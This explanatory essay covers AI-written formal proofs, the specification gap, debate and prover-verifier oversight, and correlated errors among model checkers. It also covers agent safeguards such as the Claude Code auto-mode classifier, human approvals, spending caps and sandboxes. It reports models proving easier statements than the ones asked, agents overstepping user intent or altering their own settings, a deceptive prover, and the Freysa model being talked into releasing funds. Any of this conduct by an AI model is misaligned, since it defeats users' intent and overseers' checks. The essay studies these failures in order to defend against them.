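Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how Anthropic, working with Theorem, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Theorem is a company that specialises in such proofs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

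The work started from existing fuzz tests, which run a library on generated inputs to try to make it crash. A fuzz test can try billions of inputs, but there are more possible 100-byte inputs than atoms in the observable universe. Claude proved that 239 of these test programs exit normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a condition, written into the code, that must hold). Rocq checked the proofs. Claude also patched bugs it found.

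These guarantees are narrower than "123 safe libraries" would suggest:

- They cover only what the test programs do with each library.
- They assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, a mathematical model of Linux, and a RISC-V processor. Most laptops have other kinds of processor, so they run different machine code from the code Claude analysed.
- Where Claude patched a library first, the proof doesn't apply to the unpatched copy that a user may have installed.
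- A library that never crashes can still return wrong answers.

Claude proved a much weaker property than experts have proved of seL4, but it did so for many more programs and in far less time. The original seL4 proof established functional correctness, meaning that the code does exactly what its specification requires. Experts have since proved more, and in August 2026 Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on these proofs, finished proving that seL4 on a common type of ARM processor stops an application from learning information without authorisation.

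Published counts of Claude's proof lines differ widely. Smith (2026) reports 180 million in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, while Keles puts the number at a billion. Either amount is too large for people to review by hand, but they don't need to because Rocq checks every line.

Models have also helped to prove stronger properties. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of libsignal, the software that encrypts messages in the app Signal. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys can't read the user's earlier messages. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents then searched for proofs on their own.

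Both projects worked on machine code, the instructions that a processor runs. A proof about source code applies to the program the user runs only if the compiler correctly translates that source code into machine code. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this as a reason for proving a complete program at the machine-code level on x86, the type of processor in most desktop computers. Zellic, which did that work, sells security services.

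### How well do models write proofs now?

On current benchmarks, models can write nearly all the required proofs. *DafnyBench* gives a model programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, with the hints the verifier needs removed. The model must restore enough hints for the verifier to accept each program. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that in one re-evaluation, the best model succeeded on about 89% of programs, and at least one model succeeded on about 96%.

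By October 2026, agents had proved every theorem in another benchmark, *VeriContest*, which tests programs written in Rust. According to *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), the median proof took three minutes and cost about a dollar. Among the cheaper models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 proved the fifty hardest theorems at a low effort setting, and Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, proved the ten that had cost the most. The models can't have recalled these Lean proofs from training, because none existed before. A second proving system, described in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), gets nearly perfect scores on several current benchmarks.

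In *VeriContest*, however, the problems came with specifications, which are precise statements of what a program must or must not do. Someone who asks whether a new contract is safe doesn't have a specification. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* leaves open how well the results carry over to customers' code, for which somebody has to write the specifications.

### A proved token that anyone can steal

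Suppose a token contract has a function called *move* that takes two accounts and an amount. It checks that the first account holds enough tokens, subtracts the amount from that account and adds it to the second. Alice has 100 tokens, Bob has 50 and Mallory has none. The developer asks a model to prove that no call can change the total of all balances.

If the two accounts are different, the total changes by −amount + amount = 0. If they are the same account, its balance goes down and then up by the same amount. This proves that each call leaves the total unchanged, and therefore that any sequence of calls does too.

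Proving this is useful because it would expose a mistake that lets users create tokens. If the programmer had made the function look up both balances before changing either, Alice could start with 100 tokens, send 40 to herself and end up with 140. The contract would first record her balance as 100 − 40 = 60, then overwrite that with 100 + 40 = 140. The proof would fail for that version.

Now Mallory calls *move* to transfer 100 tokens from Alice to Mallory. Alice then has none, Mallory has 100, Bob still has 50, and the total is still 150. The theorem is true and the proof checker correctly accepted the proof, but Alice has lost all her tokens because the function never checks who is calling it. Nobody asked the model to prove anything about permission.

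The specification problem is that a proof covers only what its specification requires, and people often leave out something they care about. Adding a rule about permission is not enough, because a contract can satisfy that rule and still be harmful.

| Rule added to the specification | What it prevents | What the contract could still do |
|---|---|---|
| No call changes the total | Creating tokens from nothing | Let anyone move Alice's tokens |
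| Only Alice, or someone with her approval, can lower her balance | Mallory's call above | Let Mallory register an approval in Alice's name |
| Only Alice can give approvals for her account | The forged approval | Refuse every transfer, so that Alice can never use her tokens |
| Alice can always send tokens she holds | Trapping her tokens | Let its owner replace the code, after which none of the proofs apply |

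Each rule is obvious once someone has thought of it, but nothing in the first three shows that a fourth is missing. Many real flaws are like this. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work. Standard automated tools rarely detect them because the program doesn't crash. Anthropic tried four ways of using models to find them, and the simplest worked best.

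A model can therefore help with the specification as well as the proof, by suggesting rules that the developer forgot. But the proof checker won't add any rule that the model also misses.

### Do users need to read only the proved statements?

In *Vitalik: What is the key to the next phase of Ethereum?* (May 2026), Buterin argues that users of fully verified software need to check only the statements proved about it, not its code. He suggests letting a model write the program and the proofs for hours without supervision, then reading what it has proved.

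Proving a verdict works best when the goal is much simpler than the program. Buterin's example is a STARK, a cryptographic proof similar to a ZK-SNARK. STARK software is very complicated, but its main security property fits in a sentence: if the software accepts a proof that program P turns input x into output y, then either P does so or someone has broken the underlying hash function. category.xyz's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* gives another short property, from the design of a blockchain: any transaction that the network accepts must be able to pay at least its fees. Proving this took four person-weeks of manual work in July 2025, but most users could understand the statement in a minute.

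Buterin himself lists many reasons for caution. People forget to prove important properties, or unintentionally rely on assumptions that turn out to be false. Sometimes the statement being proved is no simpler than the code. He calls one of his own examples, about a digital signature scheme, barely readable. The Signal proofs contain about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. Reading those 26,000 lines at ten seconds each would take about 72 hours, and the reader would have to know Lean and cryptography.

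Even a short statement can be misleading. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from the benchmark *FaithformBench*. Researchers gave a model a deliberately false step, "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51", to translate into Lean. The correct value is 45, because 3^(x+2) is nine times 3^x. The model's translation declared x to be a natural number (a non-negative whole number). No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. To catch this, the user would have to notice a single symbol and understand why it matters.

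*FaithformBench* found such silent changes in every specially trained translation model it tested. Tolmach and Klaus also cite an agent that got 89.5% of its formal statements past Lean's basic checks, though only 60.5% matched the original meaning. Asking another model to read the specification helps only partly. In another study they cite, model judges missed a quarter of the faults in model-written specifications. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification, but these results come from other researchers.

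Some of these failures are easy for ordinary software to detect. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) separates three checks on a proof of a Dafny program:

1. Does the verifier accept the proof?
2. Does the program promise anything that refers to the specification?
3. Does the specification match what people wanted?

Fixed software can answer the first two questions. The third is harder because a specification might contain a rule with an impressive name whose definition is just "true", so every program satisfies it.

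A model may also prove an easier statement than the one it was given. Buterin reports that Leanstral, a model that specialises in Lean, once did this to him. Users can guard against this by writing down the statement before the model starts and having software confirm that the finished proof is of exactly that statement. Keles notes that a tool called comparator is becoming the standard way to validate new Lean proofs.

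#### When the proof is about something else

A language model may prove a true statement about its own simplified version of the program. Tolmach and Klaus report that researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database. Claude's answer closely followed the textbook description of the method Etcd uses. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Formal models written by leading language models scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real program.

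An inaccurate description can still help people find bugs, because they can confirm each bug in the real program. Tolmach and Klaus mention that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, got 16 bug-fixing pull requests by having Claude write a formal description of a program. An approval needs an accurate description, because a proof that nobody can steal is worthless if the description leaves out the function that Mallory uses. For a smart contract, the proof should be about the exact machine code stored on the blockchain, and the wallet should check that the addresses and hashes match.

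Errors can also occur in the parts of a system that a proof assumes are correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog kirancodes, describes a fuzz test of a verified version of zlib, a library that compresses files. The test found a flaw that let Lean's runtime, the software that runs Lean programs, write data outside the memory reserved for it. Buterin gives the example of a partly verified cryptographic library that produced different keys from the same input on different computers, because of a fault in a part that nobody had proved correct.

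Some thefts involve no faulty code. Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* estimates that about 80% of the previous year's losses began outside the blockchain, for example with stolen keys or people who had been deceived. Proving the wallet contract correct wouldn't have stopped the Bybit theft, because the contract did what the signers had authorised.

#### Who can check the specification?

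Most users can't check a specification written in Lean, so Buterin's argument doesn't remove their need to trust someone, but it can change whom they trust. Experts could agree on one specification for ordinary tokens and publish it, and anyone could then apply it to thousands of contracts. The user's wallet would only need to confirm that a contract has a valid proof for that specification. Users would still depend on the experts, who could spend months checking a few pages instead of minutes checking each new contract.

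In *Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs*, Hirai (2026) suggests making the definitions easier to compare with reality. A programming language that takes a few pages to describe leaves far less room for hidden mistakes than one that takes tens of thousands. Many useful properties are also simple to state. One example, from *Formal verification of smart contracts made easy* by Dimitrov, Permenev and colleagues, is that users' total deposits must never exceed the money in the contract.

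People can test a specification the way they test a checker, by trying it on known flaws. With a good specification, the proof should fail for the flawed version of a program and succeed for the repaired one. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* describes bugs in real projects where a formal specification distinguished the flawed version from the repaired one but the project's own tests did not. If a token specification accepts a contract that lets anyone take Alice's tokens, the experts have to add a rule.

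For a single payment, the statement to be proved may be simple enough for the user to read: "This transaction takes at most 100 USDC from my wallet, takes nothing else, and leaves no new permission behind, whatever the contract's data when it runs." The last clause is the reason to want a proof instead of a simulation, because a proof would have to cover every value the data could take. No model could therefore have produced a valid proof for the phishing contract that pretended to give away ether.

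### Proving that two programs do the same thing

Sometimes nobody needs to write down what a program should do, because people already trust an existing version. Equivalence checking proves that two programs behave identically. A developer who says a pull request only cleans up code without changing its behaviour could attach such a proof, so the reviewer wouldn't have to take the claim on trust.

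Equivalence checking also makes it safer to use models to simplify code. Developers often write convoluted smart contracts to save fees, which makes them hard to audit. In *Verifying LLM powered Code Transformations with Equivalence Checking*, John Toman of the security firm Certora describes having a model rewrite such a contract in simpler Solidity. A separate program then proves that the two versions behave identically on the blockchain. The auditor can read the simpler version instead of the original, because the proof would fail if a mistake by the model had changed the contract's behaviour.

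Buterin also wants a model to write a very fast program directly in machine instructions and prove that it matches a slow version written for people to read. One project taking this approach is building a new version of the Ethereum Virtual Machine.

A copy proven equivalent to the original also has the original's flaws. If *move* lets anyone take Alice's tokens, an equivalent copy does too. Buterin concedes that ten provably equivalent versions of the Ethereum Virtual Machine could all contain the same fatal flaw, though he thinks this is much less likely than a flaw in one of today's versions. Proving equivalence also doesn't help when the developer meant to change the code's behavior, as in a bug fix. The developer must then specify which differences are allowed.

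Buterin recommends describing the same intention in several independent ways, such as a readable program, a list of properties and a set of examples, and then checking that they agree. If ten people each wrote the rules they expected a token to follow, at least one would probably include a rule about permission. Agreement wouldn't prove that the program matches what people want, because a proof checker can't take a human intention as input. Agreement also offers less protection if one model writes all the descriptions, because the model may overlook the same rule each time.

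### Can a model convince a weaker judge without a formal proof?

Many questions users ask cannot be stated formally. Nobody has a precise definition of a reasonable price or an honest description, for example. Researchers have therefore looked for ways a powerful model could convince a weaker judge of true claims but not false ones.

The theory began in the 1980s with interactive proofs, in which a judge asks questions instead of reading a finished proof. Suppose a colour-blind judge holds two balls that look identical, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The judge hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, the friend can always answer correctly. If they don't, the friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is one in 2²⁰, or about one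 in a million. The judge can therefore test the claim without being able to see the colours.

A verification procedure is sound if no prover, however capable or dishonest, can get a false claim accepted, except with very small probability. It is complete if an honest prover can get true claims accepted. Soundness is a much stronger guarantee than a high detection rate because it applies to every input, including those an attacker chooses. A correctly built proof checker is sound without having to ask the prover any questions.

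#### Models trained to prove their answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum trained small language models to answer a question and prove to a fixed verifier that the answer was right. The models had to find the largest number that divides two others and supply the kind of certificate shown above for 91 and 35. A model trained on accepted proofs proved its answer about 60% of the time, while one also trained on the intermediate steps did so about 96% of the time.

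For the other 4%, the user gets no proof, but the verifier doesn't accept a wrong answer either. Soundness comes entirely from the verifier, and training affects only how often the model succeeds, so a badly trained or malicious model would be useless rather than dangerous. A user wants this from a code checker too, but the verifier in this experiment needs to do only a little arithmetic. To check the claim that no stranger can withdraw deposits, the verifier would have to be a proof checker, and somebody would again have to write the specification.

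#### Prover–verifier games

Another approach is to train the judge too. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small model to judge solutions to school mathematics problems. A larger model alternated between a helpful role, writing correct solutions that the judge would accept, and a deceptive role, writing wrong ones that would fool it. As training went on, the judge became harder to fool, and people with limited time became better at assessing the solutions written in the helpful role.

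However, they became worse at spotting errors in the solutions written to deceive them. The method trained one model to explain more clearly and another to deceive more convincingly, which is a problem if the user can't tell which of them wrote the explanation. No theorem guarantees soundness here, since the judge is a model that learned to resist the deceptions it met during training.

#### Debate

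In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two models argue for opposite answers while a judge decides which is right. They reasoned that refuting a lie should be easier than defending one. Suppose one model claims that a contract is safe and the other claims that a stranger can empty it. The second model names the function that allows this, the first names the check meant to protect it, and the second shows a call that avoids the check, so the judge has to understand only that call.

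In theory, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle far harder questions by hearing a debate than by reading a single prover's proof. In the paper's experiment, a program tried to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters chose them.

Later experiments used language models as the debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked human judges questions about stories that only the debaters could read. The judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). On those tasks the debaters had no hidden text to quote, and debate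 had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone.

For real code, the main weakness of debate is that the honest side has to find the flaw. Suppose one model claims that a contract is safe because each of its 400 functions is safe, but one of those functions is not. The other model can win by pointing to the faulty function, but only if it can find it. If both debaters are copies of the same model and neither can find the flaw, the judge will hear no objection and approve the contract. Barnes and Christiano described a more general version of this problem in 2020, in which a dishonest debater makes an argument so long that neither side can locate the mistake.

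None of these experiments measured how often a judge would approve a real contract with a hidden flaw while one side was trying to get it approved. The theorems don't give that rate either, because they assume perfect debaters and a judge who never misjudges a simple final point. A human or language-model judge can be talked into approving something, as the experiments with false descriptions showed.

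A judge can avoid part of this weakness by ignoring arguments and accepting only attacks that work on a copy of the blockchain. If the critic offers no attack, the judge learns only that a critic of that ability didn't find one in the time it had.

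## What protects the user when the checker is wrong?

When nobody can prove that a contract or a payment is safe, the user has to act on a verdict that may be wrong. They can ask a second checker, but this helps only if it catches what the first one missed. They can also limit how much money any single approval puts at risk, which reduces the possible loss even if every checker is wrong.

### How much does a second checker add?

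Suppose a user goes ahead only if two checkers both approve. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be their miss rates, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both checkers miss exactly the same items. The chance that both miss a harmful item is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) derives this formula from the definition of correlation. The first term is the chance that both checkers miss an item if they fail independently, and the second is the chance added by correlation between their misses. If each checker misses 10% of harmful items and their misses are independent, 1% of harmful items get past both. If the correlation *ρ* is 0.5, the second term adds 4.5 percentage points, so 5.5% get past both. If *ρ* is 1, 10% get past both, and the second checker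 catches nothing that the first one missed.

Engineers hoped for a low *ρ* long before language models existed. For critical systems, some proposed having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, without working together, wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification, and the researchers ran every version on a million inputs. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed together, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different programmers made mistakes in the same parts.

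Language models have more in common than those students did, since they learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree when both are wrong, and that the overlap is greater among more accurate models. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The 0.77 is based on the size of numerical errors, so it can't be used directly in the formula above, but it suggests that three models don't provide three independent opinions.

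Taking a majority vote among models can be less accurate than using the best one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the user would have had to know which model to trust on each question.

Pairing models from different developers, as is often advised, did little to reduce the share of false claims that both models accepted in a study by Gorbett and colleagues. They tested 15 models on a large set of true and false claims, mostly by training simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between the models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell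 only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula shows why the gain is so small. For two checkers that each miss 10%, lowering *ρ* from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces double misses from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving both miss rates while leaving *ρ* at 0.36 reduces double misses to 2.0%. A user choosing a second checker should therefore care more about its accuracy than about who made it.

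### Second opinions on code

None of those experiments had language models check code, where the evidence is a little more encouraging. *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that each model detects a partly different set of flaws, as Dedaub's agents did. But several models can all miss the same flaw. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) gave five models 150 faulty code samples, and in 19 of them no model found anything.

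GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, now sells reviews by several models at once. According to its explanation of the design, reproduced in Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026), a reviewer with a 60% chance of catching a particular bug would catch it 84% of the time with two independent runs and 94% with three. In GitHub's tests, the gains shrank after the third run because some bugs are hard for a given model however many times it is run. Mixing models helped somewhat. For $3 per pull request, a combination of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught 66.2% of critical bugs, compared with 61.3% for the best result from repeating one of them.

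By the same arithmetic, eight independent reviewers that each catch 60% of such bugs would together catch 99.9%. GitHub's most expensive tier uses eight reviewers from three models and caught 67% in practice, at a median cost of $7.90. The comparison is rough, because the 60% was only an example and the tier's final step discards some findings, but shared blind spots probably account for much of the gap. Even 67% may be too high, because GitHub counts only the issues that some agent or person noticed.

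Users can expose some shared errors without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues suggest putting a claim and its opposite to each model separately. If two models agree that only the owner can withdraw funds, and also agree that someone else can, both must be wrong about one of the claims. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the researchers found that such contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the dataset. Most of the remaining errors were consistent, with both models accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one, so cross-questioning cannot reveal them.

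### Who gets a veto?

Extra checkers also bring extra false alarms. Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of harmful items and flag 5% of harmless ones, independently of one another. The system's miss and false-alarm rates then depend on how many checkers must flag an item before the system blocks it.

| Rule for blocking | Harmful items approved | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One checker only | 10% | 5% |
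| Any of three objects | 0.1% | 14% |
| At least two of three object | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three object | 27% | 0.01% |

Letting any one of the three checkers block a payment lets the fewest harmful payments through, but it also stops one harmless payment in seven. In practice the checkers' errors overlap, so this rule catches less harm and blocks fewer harmless payments than the table suggests.

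Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms in auto mode, a feature of its coding agent Claude Code in which a model approves or blocks the agent's commands. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. A quick filter checks every command of a risky type, and a slower check reviews only the commands the filter flags, so a command is blocked only if both stages flag it. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless commands, which would have made the product frustrating to use. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%, but the miss rate on 52 real cases of the agent overstepping rose from 6.6% to 17%.

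In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" has not asked the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic concedes that for someone who carefully reads every command, a classifier with a 17% miss rate is arguably a step backwards.

### Does it help if a person also has to approve?

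To guard against errors that two checkers share, Buterin proposes in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* that risky actions need approval from both the user and a model. The user could overrule the model only with much more effort or after a delay. He hopes that "humans and LLMs fail in distinct ways": people get distracted or tricked and don't study databases of known scams, while models make their own mistakes and are vulnerable to attacks designed for them.

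Anthropic ran an experiment for another purpose that also lets us test this hope. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or rejected the agent's commands. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. They also gave these commands to the auto mode classifier. Two of the cells below are calculated from the published totals.

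| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The results support Buterin's premise. The correlation between the testers' misses and the classifier's was only about 0.09, far lower than the correlations between models. But requiring both to approve would have reduced the share of dangerous commands that got through only from 11.0% to 10.4%, because the testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands. A second checker that misses nearly everything adds almost no protection, however weakly its misses correlate with the first checker's. If the testers had caught half of the dangerous commands, with the same correlation, about 7% would have got through.

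The testers had no code of their own at stake and may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also wants customers to use auto mode. But its records of ordinary use are consistent with the test results, with users approving 97% of the agent's requests. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show a fault. The testers' decline over a session is stronger evidence. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate didn't change.

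Many people respond to this approval fatigue by turning the requests off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission requests altogether or turned them off for commands. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. Plans arrive rarely and in a form people can judge, whereas permission requests come by the dozen and interrupt the work.

The combination may also protect users less than the low correlation suggests, because the testers never saw the classifier's verdict. When a wallet displays "safe" above the "Confirm" button, users will often just follow the label, so their misses are no longer independent of the model's. Psychologists call this automation bias. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured it in students monitoring instruments in a simulated cockpit. Students with a usually reliable computer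 aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to point out, while students without the aid responded to 97% of them.

A wallet could reduce this effect by asking the user for details they know before it shows any verdict. For example, the user could pick the recipient from their contacts and type the amount. Fixed software can then compare the transaction with what the user entered, while the model examines the contract, which the user can't read. The wallet should also ask rarely, because someone who confirms one large payment a month has time to spend five minutes on it.

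### How good is the classifier now?

The 89% detection rate in the experiment applies to obviously dangerous commands. To test the classifier against deliberate attacks, Anthropic hired the safety company Apollo Research to insert harmful actions into records of real coding sessions. After Apollo shared some of its successful attacks, Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about what it was protecting. Its miss rate then fell from 12% to 7% in a test that included attacks Anthropic had never seen. But the classifier missed most of the risky actions in an outside test of deliberately ambiguous tasks, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

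Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved commands themselves and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and people who prefer manual approval may do riskier work, so the difference may not be due to auto mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for important changes to systems that customers rely on.

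### What happens when someone keeps trying?

A low miss rate doesn't stop an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past the checker, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Attackers who learn from each refusal can do better, as they did against the review tools that Alexopoulos and colleagues tested.

In a public contest in November 2024, the organisers gave a language model called Freysa control of a pool of cryptocurrency and instructed it never to release the money. Anyone could pay to send Freysa a message, and participants could read one another's attempts. Most of each fee went into the pool, and the fee rose as the contest went on. The first 481 messages failed, but the 482nd got the model to transfer the whole pool, about $47,000.

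By the standards of most tests, Freysa guarded the prize very well. Someone who saw the first 300 messages fail would have concluded from the 3/*n* rule that the miss rate was probably below 1%, and may well have been right. The fees made each attempt expensive but also enlarged the prize, so the incentive to keep trying grew with the cost.

One remedy is to limit the number of attempts. Claude Code stops and asks the user after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. This helps restrain an agent that keeps looking for a way around a refusal, but three attempts can be too many if the classifier often misses dangerous actions. If each dangerous action had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three would get through 43% of the time. Limits also work only if the system can identify who is making the attempts. An outsider who can open new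 accounts gets more attempts with each one.

### Limits that don't depend on the verdict

Freysa lost everything because one approval released the whole pool. If the contract holding the money had paid out at most $100 a day, the sender of the winning message would have received $100.

A daily cap limits a user's loss to the cap multiplied by the number of days until they notice the theft. At $100 a day, a week's loss can't exceed $700. This limit doesn't depend on the model's miss rate, so it holds even if the model has a backdoor and approves every theft. Someone still has to check the account, because a thief who goes unnoticed for a year can take $36,500. A cap on each payment can't replace a daily cap, because a hundred payments of $100 in a day would add up to $10,000.

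Buterin suggests letting a user's software agent spend up to $100 a day without approval and requiring approval above that. This limits losses, and because the user gets fewer requests, they are more likely to consider each one carefully. He would also restrict how many transactions the agent can send and what data they can contain. Otherwise a hijacked agent could publish the user's private information on the blockchain, hidden in a series of tiny payments.

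A spending cap has to count permissions as well as outgoing payments, or it would let through the unlimited USDC approval described earlier. It also needs a price for each token, unless the user restricts the agent to a few tokens with known prices.

The model also can't be allowed to change the limit. Buterin's post quotes critics of OpenClaw, a popular program for running agents, who found that its agents could alter critical settings without anyone's approval. In his own set-up, a separate program controls access to his email and messages. The model can use it to read them or to send a note to Buterin himself, but he has to confirm a message to anyone else in a window that opens. He recommends building wallets the same way, which would keep the keys in a small, ordinary program that doesn't take instructions from web pages.

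A list of approved recipients is stricter than a cap. If a company's savings can go only to its own everyday account, as Rivas and colleagues suggested for Bybit, an attacker who fools every checker can still only move the money to that account. The list is weakest when someone adds a recipient, because a thief who gets their own address approved is no longer blocked by it. Additions therefore need more protection than payments do. Lists suit salaries and rent better than shopping, where the best offer often comes from a shop the user has never dealt with.

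A delay can give the user time to stop a payment that the checker wrongly approved. A wallet could hold any payment to a new recipient for 24 hours and let the user cancel it in the meantime. Bank customers often have this chance to change their mind, but owners of blockchain accounts normally don't. The delay works only if the user receives a warning through a channel the attacker doesn't control, and if cancelling requires a different key from the one that may have been stolen. It is of little use for trades, since the price may have moved by the next day.

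For programs, the equivalent of a cap is a sandbox, a closed-off environment that restricts what software can reach. Buterin starts most of his agents in one where they can see only a single folder and any files he has listed. If a checker wrongly approves a malicious program and the user runs it there, the program can't read the user's wallet keys, because they aren't in the folder. Anthropic's engineers consider sandboxes safe but laborious. Someone has to configure each new ability, and a task that needs the internet or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. A sandbox also protects only the machine where people test the code. Once they merge the code into a product, it runs with whatever access the product has.

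The losses from merged code have no natural dollar limit, and a single line can expose every customer's data. Companies can release a change to a small share of customers first and withdraw it if something goes wrong. That catches crashes sooner than quiet data theft, and it isn't possible for a smart contract whose code nobody can replace.

### What do current products allow?

GitHub's rules have changed quickly. A project can require a minimum number of approvals before anyone merges a pull request. In January 2022, GitHub (2022) added a setting that stops automated scripts from giving these approvals, because developers could use a script to approve their own changes. In 2025, GitHub still described the pull request as a guarantee that "nothing ships until a person is willing to own it".

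On 1 September 2026, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that an approval from Copilot, its AI reviewer, can count towards the approvals a pull request needs. The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators who turn it on can restrict it to certain files, such as documentation but not payment code. The approval lapses if the author changes the pull request afterwards, which stops someone from getting a harmless version approved and then swapping in a harmful one.

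Ten days later, according to GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026), Copilot also began to close its own comments once it judges that the author has dealt with them. In a project that requires one approval and lets Copilot give it, Copilot can now raise an objection, accept the author's answer and give the only approval the change needs.

Anthropic sells a more finely adjustable version. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* explains how a project can set the number of people who must approve a change according to which files it touches, so that billing code needs two people and routine test files need one. The rules come from the project's main version, not from the pull request, so an author can't loosen them in the same change that they are meant to govern. The documentation is frank about ways in which code can still be merged unread:

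- Authors can count as one of the required people, so a rule that asks for one person may be satisfied by whoever wrote the code.
- Claude's approval can fill GitHub's requirement for one approval.
- A rule that tells Claude to approve does not by itself start a review, so Claude may approve a change that nothing has examined.

A careful administrator can close each of these gaps by changing a setting. But the person who relies on the finished software can't see those settings, and an "approved" badge looks the same whether two engineers read the change or nobody did.

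Some of auto mode's rules are worded as fixed limits but work only if the model detects a violation. Anthropic says the classifier should never approve sending a user's code or secrets to outsiders, even if the user has asked for it, but the classifier still has to detect that a command would do this. A sandbox without internet access would stop the leak even if the classifier missed it.

Payment schemes for agents rely more on limits outside the model. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, users sign the exact basket and price if they are present. If they will be away, they sign conditions in advance, such as a maximum price and an expiry date, and the agent can buy within them. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payment company Stripe announced the same month, gives the agent a payment token that works for one seller, up to a set amount and for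 a limited time, so someone who tricks the agent can't use the token to spend more than that amount or to buy from another seller.

Wallets controlled by smart contracts can enforce such limits on the blockchain itself. Safe, the wallet software that Bybit used, has an optional allowance that lets a chosen address spend up to a fixed amount per day or month without further signatures. A user could give that address to an agent and keep the rest of their money out of its reach. But the allowance restricts only that address. The wallet's owners can still move everything with their own signatures, and the attackers obtained those signatures from Bybit.
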